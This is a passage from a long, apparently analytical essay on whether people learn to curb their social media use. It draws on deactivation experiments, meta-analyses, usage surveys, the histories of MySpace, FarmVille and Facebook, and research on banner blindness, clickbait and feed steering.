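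*Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a German experiment that asked some people to give up their smartphones for a week and others to use them for an hour less each day. Both groups reported better life satisfaction and less depression and anxiety than people who carried on as usual. Four months later, the benefits were larger and more stable in the group that had only cut down. However, participants reported their own phone use, which people often estimate badly.

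### The limits already on the phone

iPhones and Android phones come with tools for setting time limits, so most people who want one don't need to install anything. Allcott and colleagues write in their policy brief that people rarely use such tools, partly because companies place them deep in settings menus, but they give no figure. Platforms' own reminders may not help much either. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority concludes that TikTok's daily reminders to teenagers seem to have had minimal effects on their use.

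Most built-in limits also let the user continue immediately. Some people surveyed by Haliburton and colleagues had installed the app one sec after the iPhone's limits failed to stop them. One respondent had tried setting limits and deleting apps, but "always just passed by that" or opened social media in a browser.

The 2020 experiment gives some idea of how much overriding matters, although its limits were mostly harder to override. The limits would have cut participants' earlier use across all apps by an average of 53 minutes a day if people had kept to them strictly. Use of the six main apps fell by only 22 minutes a day, mainly because people gave themselves extra time. A limit that nobody can extend avoids this problem, but people may abandon it the first time they need the app for something important. A short delay might be a good compromise if the temptation passes within a few minutes.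 Allcott and colleagues are testing this by comparing the different waiting times in their experiment, and were still preparing the results in June 2026.

Some people look for stronger tools without being prompted by a researcher. The app one sec, which slows down other apps, had about 250,000 downloads when Time wrote about it, while its Android version was still in testing. That is a lot for an app of this kind, but small compared with the more than five billion people who use social media.

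## Experiments in which people leave social media for a time

A time limit reduces use, but a complete break also lets people find out what life without a service is like. If they overrate the service, they might realize this after a few weeks away and then use it less without any help. Economists examine this with deactivation studies, which pay randomly chosen users to stop using a service for a set time. For a break to lead to lasting correction, people would have to feel better, notice the improvement, and stay away, or at least cut down, after the payments stop.

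### Four weeks without Facebook

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) report an experiment they ran before the American midterm elections of November 2018. They advertised a study of "internet browsing" on Facebook and recruited 2,743 people who used the site for more than 15 minutes a day. Each participant named the smallest payment they would accept to deactivate their account for four weeks, and a computer had already chosen an offer. If the offer was higher than the participant's figure, they received the full offer and had to deactivate. If it was lower, they kept their account and did not receive the offer.

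People do best under these rules by answering honestly, because the amount they ask for affects only whether the deal goes ahead, not how much it pays. Someone who would leave for $80 but asked for $120 would miss an offer of $102. Nearly all the offers were either $102 or nothing, assigned at random. So among the 61% of participants who asked for less than $102, chance determined who left Facebook. The researchers checked the paid group's profile pages about four times a day, and more than 90% complied.

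The break freed about an hour a day. People in the paid group said they spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news, and their political opinions moved slightly toward the center. Their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, the same as from paying people to cut down in the 2020 phone experiment. On a life-satisfaction scale that runs up to 21, this meant a gain of about 0.6 points on an average of 12.3.

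Some people gained much more than others. One participant went back to reading and playing the piano, while another "felt very cut off" from people they liked. The benefit was larger for people who were less happy at the start and for those with less company offline.

About 80% of the paid group said the break had been good for them. But the researchers also texted everyone daily questions, such as how happy they felt right now, and the answers showed no clear improvement. People may have valued the extra time or the feeling of control, which questions about their current mood would not capture. They may also have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, although the results were similar whether or not participants suspected that the study aimed to show Facebook was bad for people.

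About four weeks after the break, the paid group reported using the Facebook app for 12 minutes (23%) less per day than the others. But among iPhone owners who copied the figure from their phone's settings, the reduction was 8%, and chance could explain it. Direct checks of accounts showed that 11% of the paid group were still off Facebook one week after the break, compared with 3% of the others. After nine weeks the figures were 5% and 2.5%, so the month away had led about one extra person in 40 to stay off for that long.

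The researchers also asked participants, before and after the first break, how much money they would want for a second four weeks off. Compared with the group that had stayed on Facebook, the paid group lowered its price by $14 to $18, or up to 14%. Becker and Murphy's rational user would have foreseen how a break would change their habits and allowed for it in the first answer, so the drop suggests that people learned something they had not expected.

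Even this modest drop may overstate the effect of time away from Facebook. After people in the paid group learned that they would receive $102, they asked for much more for the second month than they had for the first, and some of their comments suggest that the offer had influenced them. If that influence faded during the break, it caused part of the later drop. After four weeks away, people still asked for most of the amount they had wanted before the break.

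### Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 election

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers offered a randomly chosen 27% of them $150 to stay off either Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the American presidential election. They offered the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Both groups therefore knew they were in a deactivation study, so any difference between their answers was less likely to come from expectations alone.

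At the end, participants said how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. A combined score improved by 0.060 standard deviations for those who left Facebook and by 0.041 for those who left Instagram. Either gain would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 52nd percentile. Together, the gains are about equal to four in every hundred people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes."

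The Facebook result is very unlikely to be due to chance. The Instagram result is less certain because the researchers examined 61 outcomes, many of them political, and with so many tests some will look significant by chance. Once they corrected for this, the Instagram effect no longer met the standard they had set in advance. Women aged 18 to 24 gained more from leaving Instagram (0.111 standard deviations), but the researchers had not planned that comparison. The gains from leaving Facebook were larger among people over 35.

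Phone records from about a quarter of the participants show that people who left Facebook spent 37 minutes a day less on it but only nine minutes less on their phones overall. People who left Instagram spent 20 minutes a day less on it and did not measurably reduce their total phone use. In the 2018 study, time on other social media fell during the break, but that result relied on self-reports. The 2020 study mostly measured the effect of replacing one app with several others, so its results don't show how people would feel if they left all social media.

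Fewer than 1% of the people who saw an invitation completed the experiment, and participants had to be willing to leave for $25 a week. Meta, which owns both services, ran the deactivations, and several of its employees are coauthors. The academic authors took no pay from the company and had the final say on the analysis and text.

### Why the reviews disagree

Most other experiments on breaks are far smaller. Radtke, Apel and colleagues (2021), in *Digital detox*, reviewed 21 studies and found that some reported benefits, others no effect, and a few harm. The median study had 98 participants. With two equal groups, a study of that size can distinguish a difference from chance only if the difference is about 0.4 standard deviations or more, over four times the effect in the 2018 Facebook experiment.

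Researchers try to overcome this problem with meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Lemahieu, Vander Zwalmen and colleagues (2025) pooled ten studies in *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* and found no significant effect. Burnell, Meter and colleagues (2025) pooled 32 studies in *The effects of social media restriction* and found a small benefit. A 2024 review by Ferguson found no effect overall, but Thrul, Devkota and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed it in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits* and concluded that the result depends on how long people stay away.

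| Review | Studies included | Outcomes | Average effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemahieu and colleagues | 10 studies of complete breaks, with 4,674 people; not all had a separate control group | Positive feelings, negative feelings and life satisfaction | No significant effect on any of the three |
| Burnell and colleagues | 32 articles on randomized trials of breaks or reduced use, with 5,544 people | Any measure of subjective well-being, including symptoms of depression | 0.17 better |
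| Thrul and colleagues | 20 of Ferguson's 27 studies, covering breaks or reduced use | Mental health | 0.175 worse for less than a week; 0.156 better for a week or more |

The first two reviews conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A result that isn't statistically significant can still be compatible with a small benefit, especially when a review has only ten studies with mixed results. Among those ten, the 2018 Facebook experiment found that a break raised life satisfaction, while two others found that it lowered it. Burnell and colleagues had more trials and could estimate the average more precisely. Their range of plausible values runs from 0.08 to 0.27, which includes the 2018 result, but both results from 2020 fall below that range.

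The choice of outcomes may also affect the results. *The effects of social media abstinence* leaves out measures of depression and anxiety, both of which improved in the 2018 experiment. It treats good and bad feelings separately, which can reveal offsetting effects. In *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects*, for example, participants had fewer bad feelings but also fewer good ones during a week of restricted use.

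The difference between quitting and cutting down probably explains less, since Burnell and colleagues included both and found no consistent difference. Eligibility rules more clearly affected which evidence counted. Lemahieu and colleagues excluded a trial by Mikami and colleagues, partly because its participants had more psychological symptoms than usual and already thought social media was harming them. According to Simply Psychology's *Logging Out Or Leaning In?*, people in that trial who gave up social media did better on some measures over six weeks than a control group. The exclusion makes sense for a review of the general population, but people like these have the most reason to correct their use.

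The reviews also disagree about whether the length of the break matters. Those by Lemahieu and by Burnell found no consistent relationship between length and benefit, so they don't support the idea that a break is harmful for the first few days and then helps as the habit fades. The breaks in Lemahieu's review lasted from one to 28 days, most often seven, according to SuchScience's *New study finds social media breaks don’t improve mood*.

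Comparing studies of short breaks with studies of long ones can mislead, because the studies may also differ in other ways. Randomly assigning people to breaks of different lengths is a better test. Hall and colleagues did this with breaks of one to four weeks and found no effect on daily well-being at any length, but they had only 130 participants. In the 2018 Facebook experiment, the text-message data showed no sign that mood improved as the weeks went on. The three-week break that Thrul and colleagues tentatively suggest as ideal therefore has little support so far.

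The pooled estimate of 0.17 may be too high. If researchers and journals are more likely to publish small studies that find a benefit than ones that don't, pooling them will exaggerate the average. The two largest experiments mostly avoid this problem. They found effects of 0.09 for leaving Facebook in 2018, then 0.06 for leaving Facebook and 0.04 for leaving Instagram in 2020. These figures are probably closer to what the average adult gains by leaving one service for a few weeks.

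### A detox that people chose

Calvert, Cipriani and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health*, report much larger improvements. They observed 373 Americans aged 18 to 24 for two weeks, then invited them to spend a week off Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and X. The 295 who accepted cut their use of these services from 1.9 hours a day to half an hour, though about two-thirds still used Instagram. Their symptoms of depression fell by 24.8%, anxiety by 16.1% and insomnia by 14.5%, while loneliness did not change. Each improvement was about 0.4 standard deviations, more than four times the effect in the 2018 Facebook experiment.

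Participants chose the detox rather than being randomly assigned to it, and the published improvements compare them with their own earlier scores. They might have felt better that week for other reasons, such as exams ending or expecting the detox to work. The 78 people who declined were similar at the start, but the published percentages do not subtract any change in that group's symptoms over the same week.

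The largest improvements are especially hard to interpret. Among 18 participants with moderately severe depression, the average score fell from 16.7 to 8.2 on a scale that runs to 27, while the 153 participants without depression hardly changed, from 2.4 to 2.0. The detox may mainly help people in distress, but chance variation between weeks could also produce this pattern. People who score unusually high have often answered during a bad week, and they tend to score lower the next time even if nothing is done. A randomly chosen control group would have shown how much of the fall was due to the detox.

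Participants also used their phones to rate their mood, anxiety and difficulty functioning each day, and none of these ratings changed significantly during the detox. As in the 2018 Facebook experiment, people reported a clear improvement when they looked back over a period but not when they described how they felt at the time. Their total screen time rose slightly, so they seem to have spent the saved time on other phone activities. The study ended with the detox week, so it can't show whether anyone kept to the lower use afterward.

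### What it takes to leave alone, and together

In all these experiments, people left social media while most of their friends stayed. Bursztyn and colleagues separated the effect of leaving from the effect of being left out. On average, the college students in their experiment wanted $55 to give up TikTok for four weeks on their own, but would have paid $24 for all the participants at their university to give it up.

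Together, the two answers show how much other people's use matters to a student who isn't on TikTok. For the average student, being on TikTok with everyone else is worth $55 more than being the only one off it, and having everyone off it is worth another $24. So a student who is off TikTok is 55 + 24 = $79 better off over the four weeks if the other participants are off it too. Since the student isn't using the app in either case, the $79 measures how much worse it is to be off TikTok while others are on it, rather than the pleasure of watching videos.

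Bursztyn and colleagues found the same broad pattern for Instagram. On economists' usual measure, students benefited from both platforms, but once the researchers counted the harm to non-users, both platforms made students worse off on average. They also report that large shares of active users would prefer each platform not to exist.

People can easily say they would like TikTok to disappear, so the researchers used incentivized questions, in which answers can affect what participants receive or give up. As in the Facebook experiment, the incentives discourage exaggeration, because a student who overstated their dislike of TikTok would risk paying for a shutdown they didn't want.

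People's valuations are unstable even with real stakes. The $102 offer seems to have influenced what Facebook users asked for next. People also tend to demand much more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Allcott and colleagues cite a survey by Sunstein in which the median person would pay $1 a month for Facebook but wanted $59 a month to go without it. The $55 for leaving TikTok by oneself and the $79 could both be too high for this reason. The $24 is an amount students would pay, so this tendency would, if anything, make it too low. The conclusion that they would rather everyone left requires only that this figure be above zero.

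Another objection is that students might want a shutdown to help them control themselves. That could explain part of the $24, since a student who can't stop watching might pay for a month without the app. A wish for self-control can't easily explain the $79, because the student is off TikTok in both situations being compared.

It is less clear how far the result extends. Students who would pay for a month without TikTok on campus might still object to losing it for good, and older adults may depend less on what their peers are watching. The experiment also removed only one app, and if everyone moved to another video feed, the students might soon be in a new trap. On the other hand, a shutdown among participants at one university leaves friends elsewhere on TikTok, so students may have expected to still feel somewhat left out. A wider shutdown could be worth more to them.

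### What people notice and what lasts

A rough calculation shows how long a user would need to detect a gain of 0.09 standard deviations. Suppose the user's mood varies from day to day as much as well-being varies between people, and each day is independent of the last. If the user compares n days on a service with n days off it, the typical chance error in the difference is √(2/n) standard deviations. For the user to be fairly confident that a difference is real, it should be about twice that error:

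0.09 = 2 × √(2/n), so n ≈ 990.

The user would need about 990 days with the service and 990 without it, more than five years in all. Someone who gained 0.5 standard deviations would need about 32 days of each. People who are badly affected therefore have a reasonable chance of learning from a break, but the average user has almost none if they judge by mood alone.

People can also judge a break by changes that are easier to notice than mood, such as having an extra hour a day or playing the piano again. This may be why four in five people in the 2018 experiment thought the break was good for them when their daily mood had hardly changed. But nearly nine in ten had reactivated their accounts within a week of its end, so thinking a break was good did not usually lead people to extend it.

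In interviews after the 2018 experiment, some people who had gone back to Facebook said they now skipped the news feed and looked only at their groups, or had removed the app from their phones and used Facebook only on a computer. These changes could be lasting individual correction, which a check of whether an account is active would miss. People also reported lower use a month later, which is consistent with the interviews, but the iPhone figures showed a much smaller reduction, which suggests that some of them overestimated how much they had changed.

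Other studies also find that some of the reduction lasts, at least for a while. According to *Effects of a 14-day social media abstinence on mental health and well-being*, studies reviewed by Radtke and colleagues found lower screen time both during and after a detox. When Castelo and colleagues blocked mobile internet for two weeks, about a third of the fall in screen time remained two weeks later. None of these results shows what happens after a year. A week may do little to weaken the habit, since participants in *Restricting social networking site use* craved social media neither more nor less during their week of restricted use.

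Some people also learn that they miss the service. Before the 2018 experiment, two-thirds of participants agreed that people who spent less time on Facebook would soon realize they didn't miss it. After four weeks, the group paid to leave was less sure of this than the group that had stayed. This is to be expected if the TikTok results also apply to Facebook, because someone who takes a break alone learns only what it is like to be away while their friends are still there.

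## Falling use and declining platforms: what the records and surveys show

People who quit in an experiment leave a service that their friends still use. If millions of users cut back in the same years, each of them would miss less. In autumn 2025, the *Financial Times* journalist John Burn-Murdoch reported that such a widespread decline in use might be happening, without experiments or payments.

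### A peak in 2022

The newspaper had asked GWI, a company that surveys internet users, to analyze the habits of 250,000 adults in more than 50 countries. Across the developed world, people aged 16 and over spent an average of 2 hours 20 minutes a day on social media at the end of 2024, according to The Irish Times's reprint of the article. That was about 15 minutes, or almost 10%, less than in 2022. Use fell most among teenagers and people in their twenties, who had been the heaviest users, though 16- to 24-year-olds still spent more than two and a half hours a day (FlowingData, 2025).

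If the figures are right, this is the strongest evidence so far that people can correct for social media on their own. Laws are an unlikely cause, since even Australia's age limit for social media accounts took effect only in December 2025. The fall is also fairly large compared with the effect in the 2020 phone experiment, where time limits that researchers helped people set cut use of six apps by 22 minutes a day.

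Burn-Murdoch argues that the fall is more than the end of a pandemic surge, because use rose and fell in a smooth curve over more than a decade. GWI's worldwide averages fit that account less well. They rose from 2 hours 22 minutes in 2020 (Buchholz, *These are the countries that spend the most and least time*, 2020) to 2 hours 27 minutes in 2022 (World Economic Forum, *Which countries spend the most time on social media?*, 2022), then fell to 2 hours 21 minutes by early 2025 (AAP, *Digital 2025*). That fall was only about 4% and left use almost where it had been in 2020. Use had also leveled off or shrunk in many countries by early 2020, before the pandemic reversed the trend, so an observer could have announced a peak then too.

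North America is the main exception. Use was still rising there, and by 2024 it was 15% higher than in Europe. This is some evidence against the idea that people learn from experience, because Americans have had Facebook and YouTube for as long as anyone.

S&P Global's *Social media in the US is still driven by a generational divide* (2025) found that American adults' use fell from 2.7 hours a day in early 2023 to 2.4 hours in September 2025. But among adults in Generation Z, the youngest group, it rose from 4.5 hours to 5.1. The surveys cover slightly different years, but their results conflict on the direction of American use, and the age group that cut back most in GWI's international data increased its use in S&P Global's.

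### Asking people how long they scroll

British surveys disagree just as sharply. Keane's *Social media consumption 'peaked in 2022'* cites an industry report that daily use in the United Kingdom fell by 10.5% in a year, to 1 hour 37 minutes. At about the same time, the TouchPoints survey found a rise of nearly 20%, from about 1 hour 17 minutes a day to 1 hour 32 minutes, according to the7stars' *Has Social Media Usage Really Peaked?*. TouchPoints participants keep a diary for a week, while GWI asks people questions about their habits. A diary relies less on memory, but people still have to notice each time they pick up their phones.

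Errors in self-reports barely distort a trend if they stay the same from year to year, but they may have changed. Hutchinson (2026), in *Concerns about social media’s negative impact are growing*, reports that the American polling organization Pew Research Center found views of social media apps had become more negative over four years. If scrolling has become more embarrassing, people may admit to less of it. In the 2018 Facebook experiment, people who had taken a break reported a much larger reduction in use afterward than their iPhones recorded.

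Phone records avoid this problem. The analytics company Similarweb tracks millions of phones with their owners' consent, and DataReportal's *Digital 2026* gives Similarweb's averages for each Android app's users in August 2025. Güneş's *Dünya ortalamasını 7 saat aştık! Haftada 26 saat sosyal medyadayız* (2026), a Turkish newspaper article, gives figures from the next year's report.

| App | Daily time per user, August 2025 | Daily time in the October 2026 report |
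|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 1 hour 37 minutes | 1 hour 55 minutes |
| Instagram | 1 hour 13 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| YouTube | About 1 hour 25 minutes | 1 hour 28 minutes |

These figures show no sign of people cutting back, but they don't rule it out. The newspaper does not report how the later times were measured, so they may not be comparable with the earlier ones. The average per user can also rise because light users leave. If one person uses an app for 120 minutes a day and another for 20, the average is 70 minutes. If the second person quits, the average rises to 120, although total use has fallen.

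Average use can also fall when social media gains light users, even if nobody changes their habits, and this could explain some of the worldwide fall. Simon Kemp, who has produced the Digital reports since 2011, says that claims about the "death of social media" have no basis in reliable data. He counts 5.79 billion user identities in April 2026, 5.4% more than a year before, though some of these are duplicate or fake accounts. If the number of users grows by 4% or 5% a year while average use falls by 4% in three years, the total time people spend on social media keeps rising.

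### Where the time went

A fall in social media use is a correction only if the time doesn't go to another product designed the same way. GWI treats YouTube as a video platform rather than a social one, so someone who spends 15 minutes less on Instagram and 15 minutes more on YouTube could appear in its figures to have cut back on social media.

Broader measures don't show a fall. In DataReportal's 2025 figures, also from GWI, people spent an average of 18 hours 36 minutes a week on social networks and video platforms such as YouTube and TikTok. A year later, the figure for social media and short videos in Meltwater's *Digital 2027 Report* (2026) was 19 hours 18 minutes, according to Güneş. If the two reports count the same activities, use rose by six minutes a day in one year. The worldwide average for social media alone had fallen by the same amount over the previous three years. Time spent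 on all online media, including streamed television, rose from roughly 33½ hours a week to 34 hours 16 minutes.

Small differences in what a report counts can affect its figure more than the trend does. The July 2025 report in the same series covered social feeds and short videos and gave a figure of 13 hours 48 minutes a week, according to Net Influencer. The October report's figure was almost five hours higher.

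These broader figures also start too late to show what people did with the 15 minutes they gave up between 2022 and 2024. In the 2020 election experiment, people who left Facebook spent 37 minutes a day less on it but only nine minutes less on their phones. If the same proportion applied to the 15-minute fall in social media use, total phone time would drop by less than four minutes.

Chatbots probably took little of the time. ChatGPT came out only in November 2022, and even in late 2025 the typical Chinese internet user spent just over three hours a month on generative AI, or about six minutes a day, according to Kemp. The same user spent almost 23 hours a month on long videos. The time more likely went to video, much of which is on services that choose what to play next.

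Since 2014, the shares of people who say they use social media to keep up with friends, express themselves or meet new people have fallen by more than a quarter, while more people say they use it to fill spare time. So part of the decline in use may be in the use that people valued most. Someone who stops chatting with friends on Instagram but keeps watching its videos spends less time on the app but may be worse off.

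In RTÉ's *Why have so many people stopped posting on social media?*, Constance de Saint Laurent, a psychologist at Maynooth University, gives a plausible account of the decline in posting. People first posted less because they had grown more careful about their privacy. Platforms then filled the gaps with advertisements and posts from strangers, which made the feeds less pleasant and gave people even less reason to post. *Social media is becoming less social* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a report in which people said that pressure to post had led them to use the apps less. Being careful about privacy is a form of learning, but it protects people from exposure rather than from a feed that holds their attention. People who leave because the feed has become dull could also return if it improves.

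### MySpace: a better rival

Averages can hide the collapse of a single product. MySpace was the largest social network in the United States in the mid-2000s. The media company News Corporation bought MySpace's parent company for $580 million in 2005 and sold the site for a reported $35 million in 2011.

According to the measurement firm comScore, MySpace and Facebook each had about 70 million American visitors in May 2009. Two years later, MySpace had about 35 million and Facebook about 157 million. Facebook gained more than twice as many visitors as MySpace lost, so Americans as a whole were not leaving social networks.

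MySpace declined mostly because its product got worse and Facebook's was better, though some users may have been bored. MySpace's pages were cluttered and often slow, and its $900 million advertising deal with Google depended on traffic, which gave it a reason to clutter them further. Facebook was tidier and made it easier to find people under their real names. People who moved there were unlikely to be looking for less social networking, since it was a bigger network.

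The market did correct for a clumsy product. Users were able to leave it, even though their friends were on it, because their friends moved too. But they chose the site they liked using more, which was not necessarily the one that took less of their time. That site, Facebook, later became one of the main products people wanted to cut back on.

### FarmVille: boredom and a change of rules

FarmVille peaked at about 84 million monthly players in early 2010, less than a year after its launch. If it later declined because players had learned to resist, as Doctorow thought, the next similar game should have struggled.

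Zynga released CityVille in December 2010. Players built a town instead of a farm, and they again needed their friends' help to make progress. The game reached about 100 million monthly players within two months, more than FarmVille ever had. Some were new to these games, but with numbers that large, many were probably former FarmVille players. This suggests that players had grown bored with one game rather than begun to resist the techniques.

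In 2010, Facebook also stopped games from sending users notifications and hid much of the games' activity from people who didn't play, many of whom had complained about it. FarmVille had relied on these messages to bring players back and recruit their friends. The complaints are a modest example of collective correction without a law, though the people who complained were mostly trying to avoid the game's advertising rather than curb their own overuse.

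Zynga's wider decline came later. The company reported 72 million daily players across all its games in mid-2012 and 27 million at the end of 2013. By then, a rival company's phone game, Candy Crush Saga, had about 93 million daily players. Zynga's players had plenty of other games to move to, and many people still played a game every day.

### Facebook and American teenagers

Facebook's loss of American teenagers looks more like a change of customs. In Pew's surveys, the share of 13- to 17-year-olds who said they used Facebook fell from 71% in 2014–15 to 51% in 2018 and 32% in 2022. In emails that came to light in 2025, Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that its "cultural relevance is decreasing quickly," according to The Peak.

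Teenagers had already complained to Pew's researchers in 2013 that too many adults had joined Facebook and that it was full of drama and people who shared too much. Some kept using it anyway because they didn't want to miss out. As rivals grew, staying away became easier. Between 2014–15 and 2022, the share of teenagers using Instagram rose from 52% to 62% and the share using Snapchat from 41% to 59%, while TikTok, which didn't exist at the start of that period, reached 67%. Meta owns Instagram, so some of the teenagers who left Facebook still used a Meta product.

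Over the same period, the share who said they were online "almost constantly" rose from 24% to 46%. In 2022, 15-year-olds in the mostly wealthy countries of the OECD reported spending almost 35 hours a week on social media, or about five hours a day. GWI's main survey only covers people aged 16 and over, so it excludes this group.

Teenagers developed a shared norm that Facebook was for their parents. It spread without a law and has lasted, but it was about one brand and the people on it, and it did not protect teenagers from other brands' video feeds. If deliberate restraint had been the main reason teenagers left Facebook, the other apps should have lost them too.

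### What people say about cutting back

Surveys suggest that cutting back is common. In autumn 2024, 45% of American teenagers told Pew that they spent too much time on social media, up from 36% in 2022, and 44% said they had cut back. Yet 46% said they were online almost constantly, the same share as two years earlier. The teenagers who cut back may have been a different group from those who were always online, or they may have replaced social media with other online activities. Many may also have cut back only briefly.

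Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, found in 2024 that 48% of people aged 16 to 24 thought they spent too much time on social media. Keane reports that 68% of internet users generally had adopted some strategy for managing their time online, but only 22% had taken a deliberate break from social media. Strategies could range from using a blocking app to leaving the phone in another room at dinner.

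Greater worry about social media doesn't always come with less use. In the October 2026 results that Hutchinson describes, adults were more worried than teenagers about its effects, but the agency the7stars reports that British people over 55 are still increasing their daily use. The agency thinks it entirely plausible that people grow more frustrated with their phones while using them more each year.

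Even when people really do take a break, it may have little effect on total use. In 2018, 42% of adult American Facebook users told Pew they had taken a break of several weeks or more in the past year, and 26% had deleted the app from their phones. But 69% of American adults used Facebook in early 2019, compared with 68% a year earlier. If 42% of users each took one four-week break a year and otherwise used Facebook as before, total use would fall by only

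0.42 × 4/52 ≈ 3%.

Deleting an app can mean even less, since reinstalling it takes a minute and Facebook also works in a browser. But a survey of current users misses the clearest cases of individual correction, the people who left for good.

In the 2020 phone experiment, more than half of the participants thought they used their phones too much, yet those who received neither payments nor limits hardly changed their use over three months.

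## How users learn to resist advertising, clickbait and feeds

People can learn to resist some of a product's tricks without spending less time on it. They might stop noticing advertisements, skip clickbait headlines, or train a feed to leave out certain videos, and records of time spent would not capture these changes.

### Learning what a tactic is for

In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (1994), Friestad and Wright argue that people learn over time what marketers want, which tactics they use and how to cope with them. People use this knowledge to judge the product and the marketer.

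For example, a traveler who sees "only two rooms left" on a booking site for the first time may take it as a fact about the hotel and hurry. After seeing the same message beside every hotel, they may realize that the site uses it to rush them, and they may ignore it or trust the site less. They may also book anyway because they want the room. The model can still count this as coping, because coping means pursuing one's own goals.

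Recognizing a tactic takes some effort. According to the research summary *Persuasion and attitude change*, Campbell and Kirmani found in 2000 that whether people infer a persuader's motive depends on how easily that motive comes to mind and how much attention they have to spare. A tired viewer may know what autoplay is for and still not think of it while watching.

### Banner blindness

Web designers in the 1990s put important links in bright banners so that people would notice them, but Benway found that this could have the opposite effect. In the experiments in *Banner blindness* (1998), people searching web pages for specific items often missed the ones in banners. They missed banners near the top of the page, away from the other links, more often than banners lower down. The newsletter Usability News cites another study in which advertisements lower on the page got 77% more clicks.

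The banners in Benway's experiments contained what people were looking for, so ignoring them was a mistake. People seem to have followed a crude rule of ignoring anything that looks like an advertisement. Over hundreds of pages, this rule probably saves more time than it wastes.

The experiments alone don't show that people learned this rule from experience, since anyone looking for a link may look where most links are. Later research on text advertisements makes it more likely that they did learn it. These advertisements have no bright colors, but in *Text Advertising Blindness*, an eye-tracking study, users still tended to miss information in them, especially on the right side of the page. *The Pervasiveness of Text Advertising Blindness* notes that people expect to find certain kinds of information in certain places, and they could hardly have formed those expectations without using the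 web.

Click rates on banner ads also fell sharply in the years after the first ones appeared in 1994. Users may have learned to ignore them, but the decline could also be because the novelty wore off and each banner competed with many more.

Banner blindness may keep people from clicking on an advertisement more than it keeps them from remembering the brand. Usability News also cites a 1999 study by the research company Ipsos-ASI in which 40% of people could immediately recall an online banner, compared with 41% for a 30-second television commercial.

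### Clickbait: tired readers or new ranking rules

A clickbait headline withholds information so people have to click to get it. The website Upworthy made the style famous. In one early success, it replaced a video's plain caption, which gave only the speaker's name and the topic of family, with "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got." The video got 17 million views, as Aubin Le Quéré and Matias (2025) recount in *When curiosity gaps backfire*. By 2014 Upworthy was reaching about 50 million people a month, but its business later faltered.

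Readers may have grown tired of clickbait, but Facebook, where Upworthy found much of its audience, also changed its ranking rules. It did so in 2014 and 2016 to curb clickbait, according to *Clickbait Spoiling via Question Answering and Passage Retrieval* (2022). In *The evolution of online news headlines* (2025), Nickl, Moussaïd and Lorenz-Spreen write that Upworthy's articles became less visible once Facebook prioritized signals such as likes, shares and reading time over clicks.

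The two explanations can produce the same fall in traffic. Suppose Facebook shows a headline a million times and gets 15,000 clicks, a click rate of 1.5%. Clicks will fall to 7,500 if Facebook halves the number of showings or if readers become half as likely to click. The click rate stays at 1.5% in the first case but drops to 0.75% in the second. Researchers can therefore detect a change in readers only from the click rate, though the rate can also change because Facebook starts showing the headline to different people.

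Upworthy tested headlines by showing randomly chosen visitors different versions of the link to an article and recording the click rates. The archive of these tests covers January 2013 to April 2015 and includes 538 million showings, according to *How A/B testing changes the dynamics of information spreading* (2024). Aubin Le Quéré and Matias analyzed 8,977 comparisons from the archive. They scored each headline for concreteness on a scale up to 5, using word ratings in which "tomato" gets 5 and "idea" gets 1.62.

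They found that a headline can be too vague. In the vaguest 8.7% of tests, more concrete headlines tended to get more clicks. In the most concrete 50.9%, vaguer headlines did better, and in the rest, concreteness made no clear difference. The effects were small. Even among the most concrete headlines, the model predicts a click rate of 1.17% for a vaguer headline and 1.06% for a more concrete one.

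So Upworthy could still gain clicks in about half of its tests by revealing less. However, everyone in the tests was already on Upworthy's website, so people who had tired of its style were probably underrepresented. The analysis also pools more than two years of tests, so it can't show whether readers were losing interest over that time.

Other audiences were less receptive to clickbait. In *The curiosity effect*, Aubin Le Quéré and Matias found that readers of nine local newspaper websites preferred headlines that summarized the story. Of the nine earlier results they list, three showed that clickbait techniques put readers off, two showed that they attracted readers, and four showed no clear effect.

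Nickl and colleagues found that many features of clickbait became more common over two decades in about 40 million English-language headlines, across outlets of differing quality and political leaning. This suggests that most readers have not become immune, since publishers who track clicks should otherwise have abandoned the style. Some of the change, such as longer headlines, may only reflect that web pages have more room than newspaper columns. *Clickbait Spoiling*, however, cites a study that found a slow decline in clickbait over the decade to 2021. Both findings could be right if the most blatant headlines became rarer while milder versions spread.

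Some people learn to resist clickbait. In *SHOCKING! College professor reveals hidden secrets of news headlines. Can you guess?* (2026), Wasike reports a survey and experiment with 858 American social media users. Those who knew more about how news works were better at spotting clickbait and engaged with it less. Training in spotting clickbait also reduced engagement. But the training improved accuracy only on clickbait headlines, not on clickbait and ordinary headlines combined, so it may have made people more suspicious of headlines in general. Wasike also cites research in which continued exposure made clickbait headlines more believable, the opposite of what we would expect if people grew tired of them.

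Resistance also varies between groups. According to CSMaP's *Who's Attracted to a Clickbait Headline?*, older adults are among the groups most drawn to clickbait, even though they have had as many years as anyone to get used to it.

Even expert knowledge may not be enough to help people resist negative news. The psychologist Claire Robertson and her colleagues found that negative words made people more likely to click on Upworthy's headlines. In PsyPost's *A particular type of language boosts online news consumption*, she describes her own habit of reading bad news during the pandemic: "I knew it made me feel bad, but I kept going back."

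### Steering a feed

Persuasion is harder to recognize in a feed than in an advertisement because the tactic is in which posts appear and in what order. But users can try to influence what they are shown. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people change what they click to get better recommendations later.

Researchers built a music player and analyzed how 657 people used it in two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. Every group heard randomly chosen songs. Participants told about likes and dislikes rated an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 among those told about listening time.

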